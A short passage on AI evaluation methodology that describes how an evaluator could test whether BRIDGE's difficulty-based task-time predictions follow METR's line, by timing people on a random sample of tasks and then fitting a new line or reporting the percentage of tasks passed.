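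To find out, an evaluator could estimate the difficulties of all the tasks jointly, time people on only a random sample of a few dozen, and plot time against difficulty. If the points followed METR's line, BRIDGE's predictions for the remaining tasks would be reasonable. If they followed a different line, the evaluator could fit a new one for that field. If they followed no line, as METR found with video length, the evaluator should report the percentage of tasks passed instead of a horizon.
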